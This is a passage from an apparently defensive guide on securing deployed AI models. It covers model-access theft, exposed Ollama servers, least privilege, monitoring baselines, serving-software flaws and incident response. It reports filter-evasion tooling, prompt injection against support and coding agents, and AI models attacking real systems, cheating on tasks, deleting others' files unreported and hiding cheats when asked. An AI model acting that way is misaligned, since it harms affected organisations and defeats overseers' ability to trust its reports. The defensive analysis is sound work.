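*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) named the theft of model access. Researchers at the security company Sysdig had found attackers who broke into a server through a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and copied the cloud credentials stored there. The attackers' script could check credentials for ten AI services. To test credentials without generating a reply, they sent a model a request with an invalid limit of −1 tokens. If the credentials gave access to the model, the service returned an error about the limit. Otherwise, it denied access.

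Brucato estimated the most that such a thief could cost a victim, using the prices and limits of Anthropic's Claude 2:

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day

Here 500 is the number of thousand-token units Amazon allowed per minute, $0.016 is the average price of a unit, and 4 is the number of regions the thief uses. The result is a maximum, because it assumes the thief uses the full allowance every minute of the day. In September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* raised the estimate to more than $100,000 for a more expensive Claude model. By then attackers were also switching on models the victim had never enabled and turning off prompt logging. About 95 percent of the prompts Sysdig recorded were for role-playing, mostly with adult content.

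In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' keys to make prohibited images, and in December it sued ten unidentified members of a group of resellers. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of them, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images, including sexual images of celebrities.

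According to Microsoft's complaint, a user typed a request into a program called de3u, which sent it to the group's own proxy, and the proxy forwarded it to Microsoft with a stolen key. The program also reported when Microsoft's filters had rejected a prompt, which helped the group find wordings that got through. These are a plaintiff's allegations. Microsoft announced that the group had scraped exposed credentials from public sources, but conceded in its complaint, filed the same day, that it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys. A court order let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on.

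The seizure did not end the trade. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a marketplace, silver.inc, that sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price. Cohen and Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers between December 2025 and January 2026. Bots scanned the internet for exposed model servers, and machines tied to silver.inc tested those servers two to eight hours later on average. That timing is consistent with a single operation, but also with a marketplace whose operators use public scan results, and Cohen and Fogel allow for both. A company that buys unusually cheap access from a reseller may be a customer of this trade.

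CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes the most detailed recent case. In May 2026 a thief had a permanent access key to a victim's cloud account, but the first attempts to use a model failed, partly because the victim had never completed a required form. The thief used the key to create a temporary session with administrator rights and probably completed the form on the victim's behalf. The thief then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the host began to throttle them. That is about 1,700 a second, compared with fewer than six a second in the busiest three hours that Sysdig recorded in 2024.

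Most of these requests looked as if they came from the thief's own customers. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, notes that CrowdStrike does not report the final bill. The case also shows that temporary credentials add little protection if a permanent key with broad rights can create them. A key limited to calling one model would not have let the thief open an administrator session.

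CrowdStrike also used ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems or using them in attacks, to classify the attacks it saw in the year to June 2026. Gaining access to a model accounted for 16 percent of the techniques observed, and damaging or disrupting AI systems for 8 percent. The most common technique for damage or disruption was running up the victim's bill. These figures are shares of techniques, so they do not measure how many companies lost money.

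### Model servers that anyone can use

An organisation that runs an open-weight model has to set up its own access control, and some forget. Ollama, a popular program for running models, requires no login. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports that a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026 found 7,675 open Ollama servers, of which 4,209 (54.8 percent) showed signs of access by strangers. Rapid7 checked each server's list of models, which shows models an intruder has added but not prompts an intruder has sent, so the true share may be higher.

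*Silent Brothers*, an earlier study by SentinelLABS with the scanning company Censys, reported a far larger count of 175,108 open Ollama servers over 293 days. That total includes every server seen at any point in the period. More than a third appeared only once, and about 23,000 formed a persistent core.

About 48 percent of the servers advertised that their models could call tools. SentinelLABS considers tool access without a login the most serious risk it found, because a stranger could run commands as well as generate text. The share of servers exposed to this risk is probably lower, because a model may be able to request a tool when no software is connected to carry out the request.

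Other parts of an AI system can be exposed to the internet too. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*, reports that Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63 percent more than nine months earlier. Many of these have a login page, and Censys warns that exposure does not prove a server is vulnerable. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, describes a narrower survey that found less protection. Only 2 percent of the 36,769 exposed AI endpoints it found had an HTTP authentication gate.

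Strangers find an open server quickly. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, put 14 decoys online, and the first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks, each decoy received about 1,100 requests a day. Most requests were for lists of models and similar information, and only about 6 percent of the addresses that sent requests asked a model to generate anything. An owner who relies on slow graphics cards as a warning may therefore not notice strangers cataloguing the server.

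The example company should keep its programming agent's inference server on an internal network, require a token even there, and regularly scan its own addresses from outside.

### What a stolen key can cost

Suppose the company's support key allows up to $1,000 of spending an hour, roughly half the hourly rate in Brucato's estimate. If a thief copies the key on Friday at 18:00 and staff notice on Monday at 09:00, the thief has 63 hours to use it.

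| Arrangement | How long the thief can spend | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Key without a limit | 63 hours | $63,000 |
| Key that the company replaces every midnight | 6 hours | $6,000 |
| Key with a cap of $500 per calendar day | Half an hour on each of four days | $2,000 |
| Token that expires after an hour | Up to 1 hour | $1,000 |

The third row covers four days because Friday evening to Monday morning spans four calendar dates. The last row assumes that the thief cannot obtain another token.

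A cap limits the bill, but it can also cause an outage. If input tokens cost $1 per million and output tokens $5, the support model's normal traffic comes to about $390 a day, which leaves only $110 for busy days. A thief who starts at midnight uses up the allowance by 00:30, and the support team then gets no drafts until the next midnight. The company's backup model, with a different host, could take over if its credentials were not stored with the stolen ones.

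The host has to enforce the spending cap, because a thief who has the key to the host's service can bypass the company's proxy. Some hosts' budgets only trigger a warning, and Amazon's budget tool updates its cost figures at most about three times a day. At $1,000 an hour, a thief could spend $8,000 during an eight-hour delay.

A limit on tokens per minute acts sooner. The support model averages about 180,000 tokens a minute, so a limit of 540,000 would leave room for busy periods. A thief could then spend only about $50 an hour at the company's usual mix of input and output.

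Each application and test system should have its own key with its own cap. If two applications share a key, cancelling it stops both, so staff may hesitate for hours before doing it. With separate keys, the company can make it a rule to cancel first and investigate afterwards. If a thief uses one of the keys, the host's bill also shows which application it belongs to.

Hosts usually allow two active keys at once, which makes replacement safe. Staff create a second key, move the application to it, check that no requests still use the first and then cancel the first. Replacing keys every 90 days does little to limit the harm from a theft, since a thief could still use a stolen key for 45 days on average. Regular replacement is useful mainly as practice, so that the company knows the procedure works if a key is stolen.

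### What the agent may do

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program should run with only the permissions it needs. The example company's programming agent needs to read the repository it is working on, write to a separate branch (a copy of the code that others can review) and run tests in a container. It does not need to open other repositories, merge its own changes, publish packages or read production passwords. The March theft from LiteLLM started with a scanner that could read publishing credentials it did not need.

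Ordinary software outside the model has to check permissions. It compares each action the model requests with a list of permitted actions, then carries out the action or refuses it. A system prompt instruction never to access production servers cannot replace this check, because the model may not follow it.

Permissions limit the damage from both prompt injection and backdoors. A hidden comment in a library or a trigger planted during training can make the agent request a password file. The software that enforces the permissions refuses the request in either case, without having to determine its cause. Permissions can therefore limit what a backdoor achieves, even though tests cannot establish the limits of what it might attempt.

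Access limits do not prevent harm that an agent can do within its job. A backdoored programming agent can write insecure code with no permission beyond the one to write code, and an injected instruction can have the same effect, so somebody still has to review the result.

Tighter permissions also make an agent less useful. An agent that cannot download packages cannot upgrade a library. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues measured this loss in CaMeL, a system designed to resist prompt injection. One model plans the work from the user's request alone, while another reads untrusted material but cannot use tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a policy. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test with its security guarantees in place, while an unprotected system completed 84 percent. That seems an acceptable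 loss for an agent with access to customers' data, though somebody also has to write the policies. CaMeL relies on the model that makes the plan, so it offers weaker protection if that model has a backdoor.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege is harder to apply when one program serves many people. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept statistics. Users could choose a file for its debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own authority to change a file that the user had no right to change.

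The example company's support software could become one. It needs to look up any customer's order, so its account can read every order. If a customer's complaint contains a hidden instruction to look up somebody else's order, the model may request that order, and the database will receive only a request from a legitimate application with a valid login.

The lookup should run with the customer's rights. When the customer signs in, the support software obtains a token for that customer and attaches it to every lookup. The database then returns only that customer's orders, whatever number the model submits. The software must attach the token itself, because the model could choose the wrong customer. Customers who write by email need another check first, since anyone can forge a sender's address.

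The company should also send the reply only to the customer whose data the model could read. An injected instruction could then make the model reveal that data only to the customer it belongs to, which is harmless.

Using the person's rights is not enough for the programming agent. A senior programmer may be able to delete the production database, but an agent that repairs a test for that programmer should not. Its permissions should be the overlap of three sets:

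permitted actions = person's rights ∩ application's rights ∩ rights needed for the task

The symbol ∩ means that an action is allowed only if it is in every set. The senior programmer's rights include deleting the database, but the application's and the task's do not, so the software blocks the deletion. For a trainee, the first set excludes the payroll code, even though the application can open it for other people.

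Access rights alone do not stop an agent from using a permitted action to send data to an illegitimate destination. If the agent may read private code and contact any server, an injected instruction can make it send that code out without exceeding anyone's rights. Preventing this also requires rules about network traffic.

### Asking a person first

Some permitted actions, such as deleting data, paying money or publishing a package, could do too much damage to be left to a model. The software can hold these until a person approves them. The approver needs to see the exact command, recipient or amount from the request itself, because a model following an attacker's instructions may describe a deletion as routine cleaning. The approval should cover only that exact action, so the agent cannot change it afterwards.

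People cannot approve every step. If the programming agent carries out 1,000 tasks a day with 100 steps each, and each approval takes ten seconds, the approvals would take 278 hours a day, the work of about 35 full-time employees. Reviewers would also see almost nothing but harmless requests and soon stop reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably fine, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but it does show that asking for permission rarely changes what the agent does.

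In October 2025 Anthropic found that confining Claude Code to certain folders and network addresses cut its permission requests by 84 percent in internal use. A second model can also approve routine actions in place of the user. Anthropic's version wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions, but it missed about 17 percent of a small set of real actions that went beyond what users had asked for. That miss rate may be acceptable when an agent is editing files on a branch, but hardly when it can delete a database.

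The easiest way to reduce approvals is to make actions reversible. If deleted files stay for 30 days in a recovery folder that the agent can't access, the agent can delete files without asking. If the company later lets its support model issue refunds, it could allow refunds of up to $20 without approval. It would also need a daily limit on the total, because a malicious instruction that worked in 1,000 complaints could otherwise cost $20,000.

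### Standards for agent identity

Existing standards already cover much of this. OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, lets a person give an application limited access without handing over a password. A 2020 extension for exchanging tokens can identify both the person and the program acting for them in one token, so the receiving system can check the rights of each. SPIFFE, an open standard, gives running software the kind of signed identity that federation requires.

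The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, bases its authorisation on OAuth. Its specification warns about confused deputies and forbids a tool server from accepting tokens issued for another service. But MCP makes authorisation optional, and a server without it can expose whatever the server connects to. Cohen and Fogel found that by late January 2026 about 60 percent of the attack traffic on their decoys came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers.

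Standards are weaker when agents start other agents or work across companies. Suppose the programming agent asks a supplier's agent to test a component, and that agent calls a third. The last system in the chain must be able to check whose authority it is acting on and whether each step narrowed the permissions. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common standard for logins, concluded that existing methods work for simple cases within one organisation but do not solve this kind of delegation.

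In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing agents, and in February it announced an initiative on agent standards. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, with comments due by 2 April. The cybersecurity centre proposed a demonstration project using existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP. It asked how an agent should prove its identity, how to record the person behind an action, and how to limit the damage from prompt injection. These documents set no requirements. The example company can still use OAuth and SPIFFE for agents inside its own systems, but it would have to agree on the rules for an outside company's agent by contract.

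## What should be monitored while the model runs?

Monitoring shows what a model does within the limits set by its permissions. A model produces only text, so it can delete a file or copy a database only if some program acts on that text by starting a process, opening a file, calling a tool or making a network connection. A team can record all of these actions without understanding the weights.

On Linux, ordinary programs do these things by calling the kernel, the core of the operating system. Monitoring software attached to the kernel can record each call from outside the model's container. The record looks the same whether the cause was a backdoor, an injected instruction or an intruder.

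The usual health checks do not provide this record. CNCF, the foundation that maintains Kubernetes (software that runs containers across many machines), notes that Kubernetes isolates workloads but has no information about what they do. A container can pass these checks while the model in it leaks credentials.

Monitoring the system also does not catch harm in the text the model writes, such as a false promise about a refund or a security flaw in new code. Neither involves an unusual process or connection, so somebody still has to review the output.

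### Six signals and their baselines

A baseline describes normal behaviour, and an alert rule sets how far an event may depart from it before someone investigates. The example company's programming agent carries out 1,000 tasks a day, each with about 100 steps, so the company has plenty of normal behaviour to measure.

Process creation is the easiest signal to use on the inference server, the program that runs the model, because the server starts the same few processes at every launch and hardly any afterwards. The company can list these processes over a week and set an alert for anything else, especially a shell, the program that runs typed commands. The agent's own container starts thousands of processes because it runs tests and compilers, so its baseline should record which processes start which others. For example, a test runner often starts Python, but a test runner that starts a network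 scanner should trigger an alert.

The inference server's file access is also predictable. It reads the weights at launch and writes to its log, so any attempt to write to the weights should raise an alert. An agent searching a repository may need to open hundreds of files, so counting them reveals little. A better check is to put a fake password in a file that no task needs. An agent may open the file during a harmless search, but nobody has a legitimate reason to log in with the password, so any attempt to do so should raise an alert.

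Monitoring should cover both the volume and the destination of egress, the traffic that leaves the workload. If the inference server sends 100,000 replies a day at 2 KB each, its normal volume is 200 MB a day. An alert set at 1 GB a day would leave a thief 800 MB a day, so copying 60 GB of weights without triggering it would take 75 days. The company's private code might fit into 50 MB, so detecting its theft requires an alert based on destination.

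The company could set the alert for the agent's uploads at the 99.9th percentile of a normal month, a level that one task in 1,000 exceeds. This would produce about one alert a day even without an attack.

GPU use (the activity of the graphics chips that run the model) is most informative next to the proxy's records:

unexplained GPU time = measured time − (tokens recorded by the proxy × normal time per token)

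If a million tokens normally take ten minutes to process, the number of tokens the proxy records can be used to estimate how long the chips should be busy. If the chips are busy for three hours on a Sunday night and the proxy has recorded no requests, someone may be calling the server directly or mining cryptocurrency, or a colleague may have left a training job running by mistake. An alert when the chips are busy for at least 30 minutes longer than expected in any hour would catch all three.

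The server's list of models is worth comparing with the inventory at the same time. Cornelißen reports that 3,091 of the open Ollama servers in Rapid7's November scan listed models with strangers' markers in their names, such as "zzvitals-beacon", and 1,817 had models loaded from a bare IP address.

Token use rises and falls with working hours, so the baseline for Monday at 10:00 should be the median of earlier Mondays at 10:00. An alert at twice that figure would reveal a stolen key or an agent stuck in a loop, but not a single injected instruction among the support model's 260 million daily tokens.

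Tool-call sequences can reveal harm in which every step is allowed. The company counts how often tool b follows tool a:

P(b | a) = times b came directly after a ÷ times a occurred

If an agent reads a settings file and then sends a web request, the pair is worth an alert if the request has followed the read in only 3 of 60,000 cases, even when the agent is allowed to do both. An attacker could avoid the alert by putting a harmless step in between, so the rule should also cover pairs a few steps apart.

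A baseline has an obvious weakness: if the agent was already compromised in the week of measurement, the harmful behaviour becomes part of what counts as normal. Someone has to read the lists of processes and destinations before approving them. The company also needs a new baseline after every model update, and an update is not always an improvement. In simulated security tests, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attacked targets it had no permission to attack more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.)

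### What remains visible with a hosted model

| Signal | Model on the organisation's own machines | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Process creation | Inference server and tools | Only tools on the organisation's machines |
| File access | Weights, settings and the tools' files | Only the tools' files |
| Egress | Everything that leaves the workload | Only traffic from the organisation's applications and tools |
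| GPU use | Yes | No |
| Token use | Yes | Yes, from the host's replies and bill |
| Tool-call sequences | Yes | Yes, except for tools that the host runs |

The last row matters most, because a hosted model usually acts through the customer's own software. The example company can record every order lookup its software makes and every message it sends, even though it cannot tell which processes run on the support model's servers.

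CNCF writes that managed services handle prompt filtering, content moderation and rate limiting for the organisation using them. That is true of general filters, but the host cannot tell whether an order belongs to the customer asking about it, so the organisation has to monitor that itself.

### Isolation and default-deny egress

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends isolated environments and strict access controls for deployed models. The strictest practical control on network traffic is default-deny egress, in which a firewall outside the container refuses every connection except those on a short list. This also makes monitoring easier, because refused connections are rare and usually worth investigating, whereas a connection to an unknown server on an open network is one of thousands.

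The programming agent's list could contain the code repository, the proxy and an internal copy of the public package library. Domain name lookups need the same restriction. Otherwise an agent could look up a name that begins with a stolen password, which would send the password to whoever runs that domain's name server.

Even a short list of allowed connections can leave a route to the internet. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, attributes the July intrusion largely to poor isolation. OpenAI had separated its agents from the internet, but they could all reach a shared component that had network access, and they found a previously unknown flaw in it. The example company's package library is a similar component, so it should download approved packages on its own schedule and never fetch an address that an agent supplies.

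Isolation can also fail by mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

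A company should test whether a workload is isolated rather than rely on a diagram or a system prompt as evidence. A small program inside the agent's container can try to reach an outside address every hour, and the company should stop the agent if an attempt succeeds.

### Flaws in the serving software

The software around a model has ordinary security flaws, and several serious ones became public in the second half of 2026. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) describes one in LMCache, which speeds up inference servers such as vLLM by storing earlier calculations. When LMCache runs as a separate server, it unpacks one type of message with pickle, a format that can run code as it is loaded. An attacker can take over the process with a single message, without logging in.

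By default, this cache server accepts connections only from its own machine. But LMCache's example configuration for Kubernetes opened it to the whole network, and the process had full administrator rights in the official containers. JFrog, the security company that disclosed the flaw, did not tell operators how to check whether they had already been attacked. A company with process records could at least search them for a shell started by the cache server.

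Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reports a flaw in vLLM that lets unauthenticated users exhaust the server's memory. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, describes another in llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers as well as servers. This flaw is in an optional component for spreading one model over several machines. On 26 November, ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) listed no public attack code for it.

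Attackers can sometimes reach a service that accepts connections only from its own machine. In an attack called DNS rebinding, someone visits the attacker's web page, and the attacker then changes the address behind the page's domain name to that of the visitor's machine. The browser sends the page's next requests to a service on that machine, treating it as the same website. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that researchers used this method against NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running agents, to reach Ollama and make lasting changes to a model's behaviour.

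SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) describes the same method against Ray, which distributes machine learning work over many computers.

| Software | What an attacker can do | Affected versions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Exhaust the server's memory | 0.10.2 to 0.24.x | Fixed in 0.25.0 |
| vLLM with a separate LMCache server | Crash the server with one request | Before 0.30.0 | Fixed in 0.30.0, 22 September 2026 |
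| LMCache | Run code | 0.3.9 to 0.5.5, and test versions of 0.5.6 | No fix on 7 October; later listings give 0.5.6 as safe |
| llama.cpp | Crash the server or run code | Builds b11450 to b12657 | Fixed in b12658, 24 November 2026 |
| NemoClaw with Ollama | Alter a model's behaviour | Before NVIDIA's patch | Patched by August 2026 |
| Ray | Run code | Before 2.52.0 | Fixed; attackers were exploiting it in August 2026 |

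The entry for LMCache's fix is based on OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), which on 16 October listed only versions before 0.5.6 as vulnerable. The table omits Ollama's lack of a login for local requests because that is part of the design, and no patch will remove it.

The most worrying case is Ray, whose flaw became public in November 2025. Nine months later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies three days to fix it because attackers were exploiting it. A company that lists its model-serving software in the same inventory as its models can find affected machines on the day a flaw is announced. Where no fix exists, as with LMCache in early October, the company can close the port or switch off the component.

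### Misbehaviour without an attacker

Models sometimes take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts such actions by Claude into four groups:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
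- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its earlier incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

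Comparing traffic with a baseline of destinations and volumes would probably miss a submitted form, since a completed form is a small amount of text sent to an ordinary website. A rule based on the type of request would be more likely to catch it. For example, a research agent could be allowed to read pages but need a person's approval to submit data. Link shorteners can hide a request's final destination, so a filter should check the address where the request finally arrives as well as the one the model supplied.

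The example company may not discover an action this inconspicuous until long afterwards, when it no longer has the full text of most records. After two months, the company would know that an agent had used a web tool but not what the agent had submitted. The company should keep the destination and content of every outgoing request from the programming agent for the full six months.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the share of runs in which agents cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, and that open-weight models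 from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Every step used a permission the agent needed for the job. To catch this, a file monitor would have to check the deletion against records of who had recently opened the file.

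At 1,000 tasks a day, a model that cheats on 0.8 percent of tasks would cheat 8 times a day, and one that cheats on 8 percent would cheat 80 times. The example company's real rate is probably lower than its model's score, because Gray Swan builds its scenarios to test whether agents will cheat, and many ordinary tasks offer no tempting shortcut. Still, a tenfold difference between models suggests that choosing a different model can reduce incidents more than a better alarm could.

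The agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI tested on security tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

### Two harmful calls among 200,000

Suppose that two of the support model's 200,000 daily calls are harmful. A detector catches 95 percent of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. On an average day it catches 1.9 harmful calls and raises about 2,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real follows from Bayes' rule:

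P(harmful | alarm) = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, the share of all calls that are harmful. With d = 0.95, f = 0.01 and b = 0.00001, harmful calls cause about 0.095 percent of alarms, or one in 1,050. Reading 2,000 alarms a day at one a minute would take 33 hours, so the company would need more than four full-time reviewers, who would soon expect every alarm to be false.

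Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, an even lower base rate. A detector that wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000 would have returned about 48,000 false alarms.

The same detector works far better on common faults. If 8 of the agent's 1,000 daily tasks involve cheating, the detector catches an average of 7.6 of them and raises about 10 false alarms, so more than 40% of its alarms are real.

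For rare faults, the company can combine signals. Suppose a second signal, such as an unusual number of database rows, appears in 80 percent of harmful calls and 0.1 percent of harmless ones. If the two signals are independent, an alarm that requires both produces two false alarms a day instead of 2,000. It catches an average of 1.5 of the two daily harmful calls, so about 43 percent of alarms are real.

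It is optimistic to assume that the two signals are independent, because both may respond to long, complicated complaints, for instance. If 5 percent of the harmless calls that trigger the detector also trigger the second signal, the company will get 100 false alarms a day. It can measure this overlap on ordinary traffic before it relies on the two signals together.

Staff can score each alarm by multiplying the chance that it is real by the damage if it is, then read the highest scores first. A 1 percent chance of a $500 loss scores $5, while a 0.1 percent chance that somebody is copying the whole customer database, which would cost $1 million, scores $1,000.

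Most reported misbehaviour is minor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which a language model rated 79 percent as negligible or minor and 3.4 percent as severe. The complaints are unverified and come from people who chose to post them, so the true proportions may be quite different, but they suggest that staff could postpone most alarms if they ranked them by severity.

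A fixed rule avoids the base-rate problem because nobody has to decide whether a call is harmful. For example, if lookups run with the customer's own access rights, an injected request for another customer's order fails whether or not a detector notices it. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang describes telling five frontier models to cheat. One fixed policy, applied when the models called a tool, cut successful cheats by about 79 percent, but about a fifth of the cheats still worked. Dang's employer, Cogent, ran the experiment itself.

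Automatic blocking disrupts harmless work when the detector raises false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts by models to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That is sensible for rare and dangerous actions. But if the example company's agent stopped at every flagged step, and the detector had a 1 percent false-alarm rate per step, a harmless 100-step task would finish only about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100).

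All these calculations need a realistic detection rate. AISI estimated how many cheats its monitor missed by running it on cheats that people had found by hand, and it treats its results as lower bounds. The example company can estimate its own detection rate by staging 20 harmless imitations of an attack each quarter and counting how many trigger alerts.

### Responding to an alert

Suppose the firewall refuses a connection from one of the programming agent's containers, and somebody then tries the decoy password on another server. Two unlikely events in a row justify treating this as an incident before anyone knows the cause.

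1. Suspend the model. The person on call cuts the container off from the network and freezes it. Deleting it would destroy its memory and temporary files, which may hold the only record of what ran. If the weights could be the cause, every other task using them has to stop too. For the support model, the proxy stops forwarding requests and the backup model takes over.
2. Revoke credentials. This covers every credential the container could reach, whether or not anyone appears to have used it, and any temporary sessions created with them.
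3. Preserve the logs. Staff copy the container's disk and memory to write-once storage, pause the 30-day deletion and ask any host involved to keep its own records. A self-run model can help to read them, as Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) recounts.
4. Return to a known version. The company rebuilds the machine and loads signed copies of the weights, adapter, chat template and settings. If a backdoor came from the fine-tuning data, every version trained on that data has it, and the company has to go back to the original model. With a hosted model, it can request an earlier dated version if the host still offers one.
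5. Notify the people affected. These include customers, the regulator if personal data leaked, the host or developer, and any outside organisation whose systems the model touched. Anthropic notified each government agency involved in its October cases.

The person on call should be able to carry out the first two steps without asking a manager. A false alarm would leave the programmers without their agent for an afternoon, whereas Hugging Face's intruder moved through several internal clusters in a weekend.

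If several agents share notes or earlier solutions, restoring the weights may not be enough. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 34 percent when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

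A bad solution is therefore unsafe to leave where other agents can read it, even if it is marked as rejected. The company should move it from the shared record to the preserved evidence, then restart every agent that could have read it, giving each an empty history.
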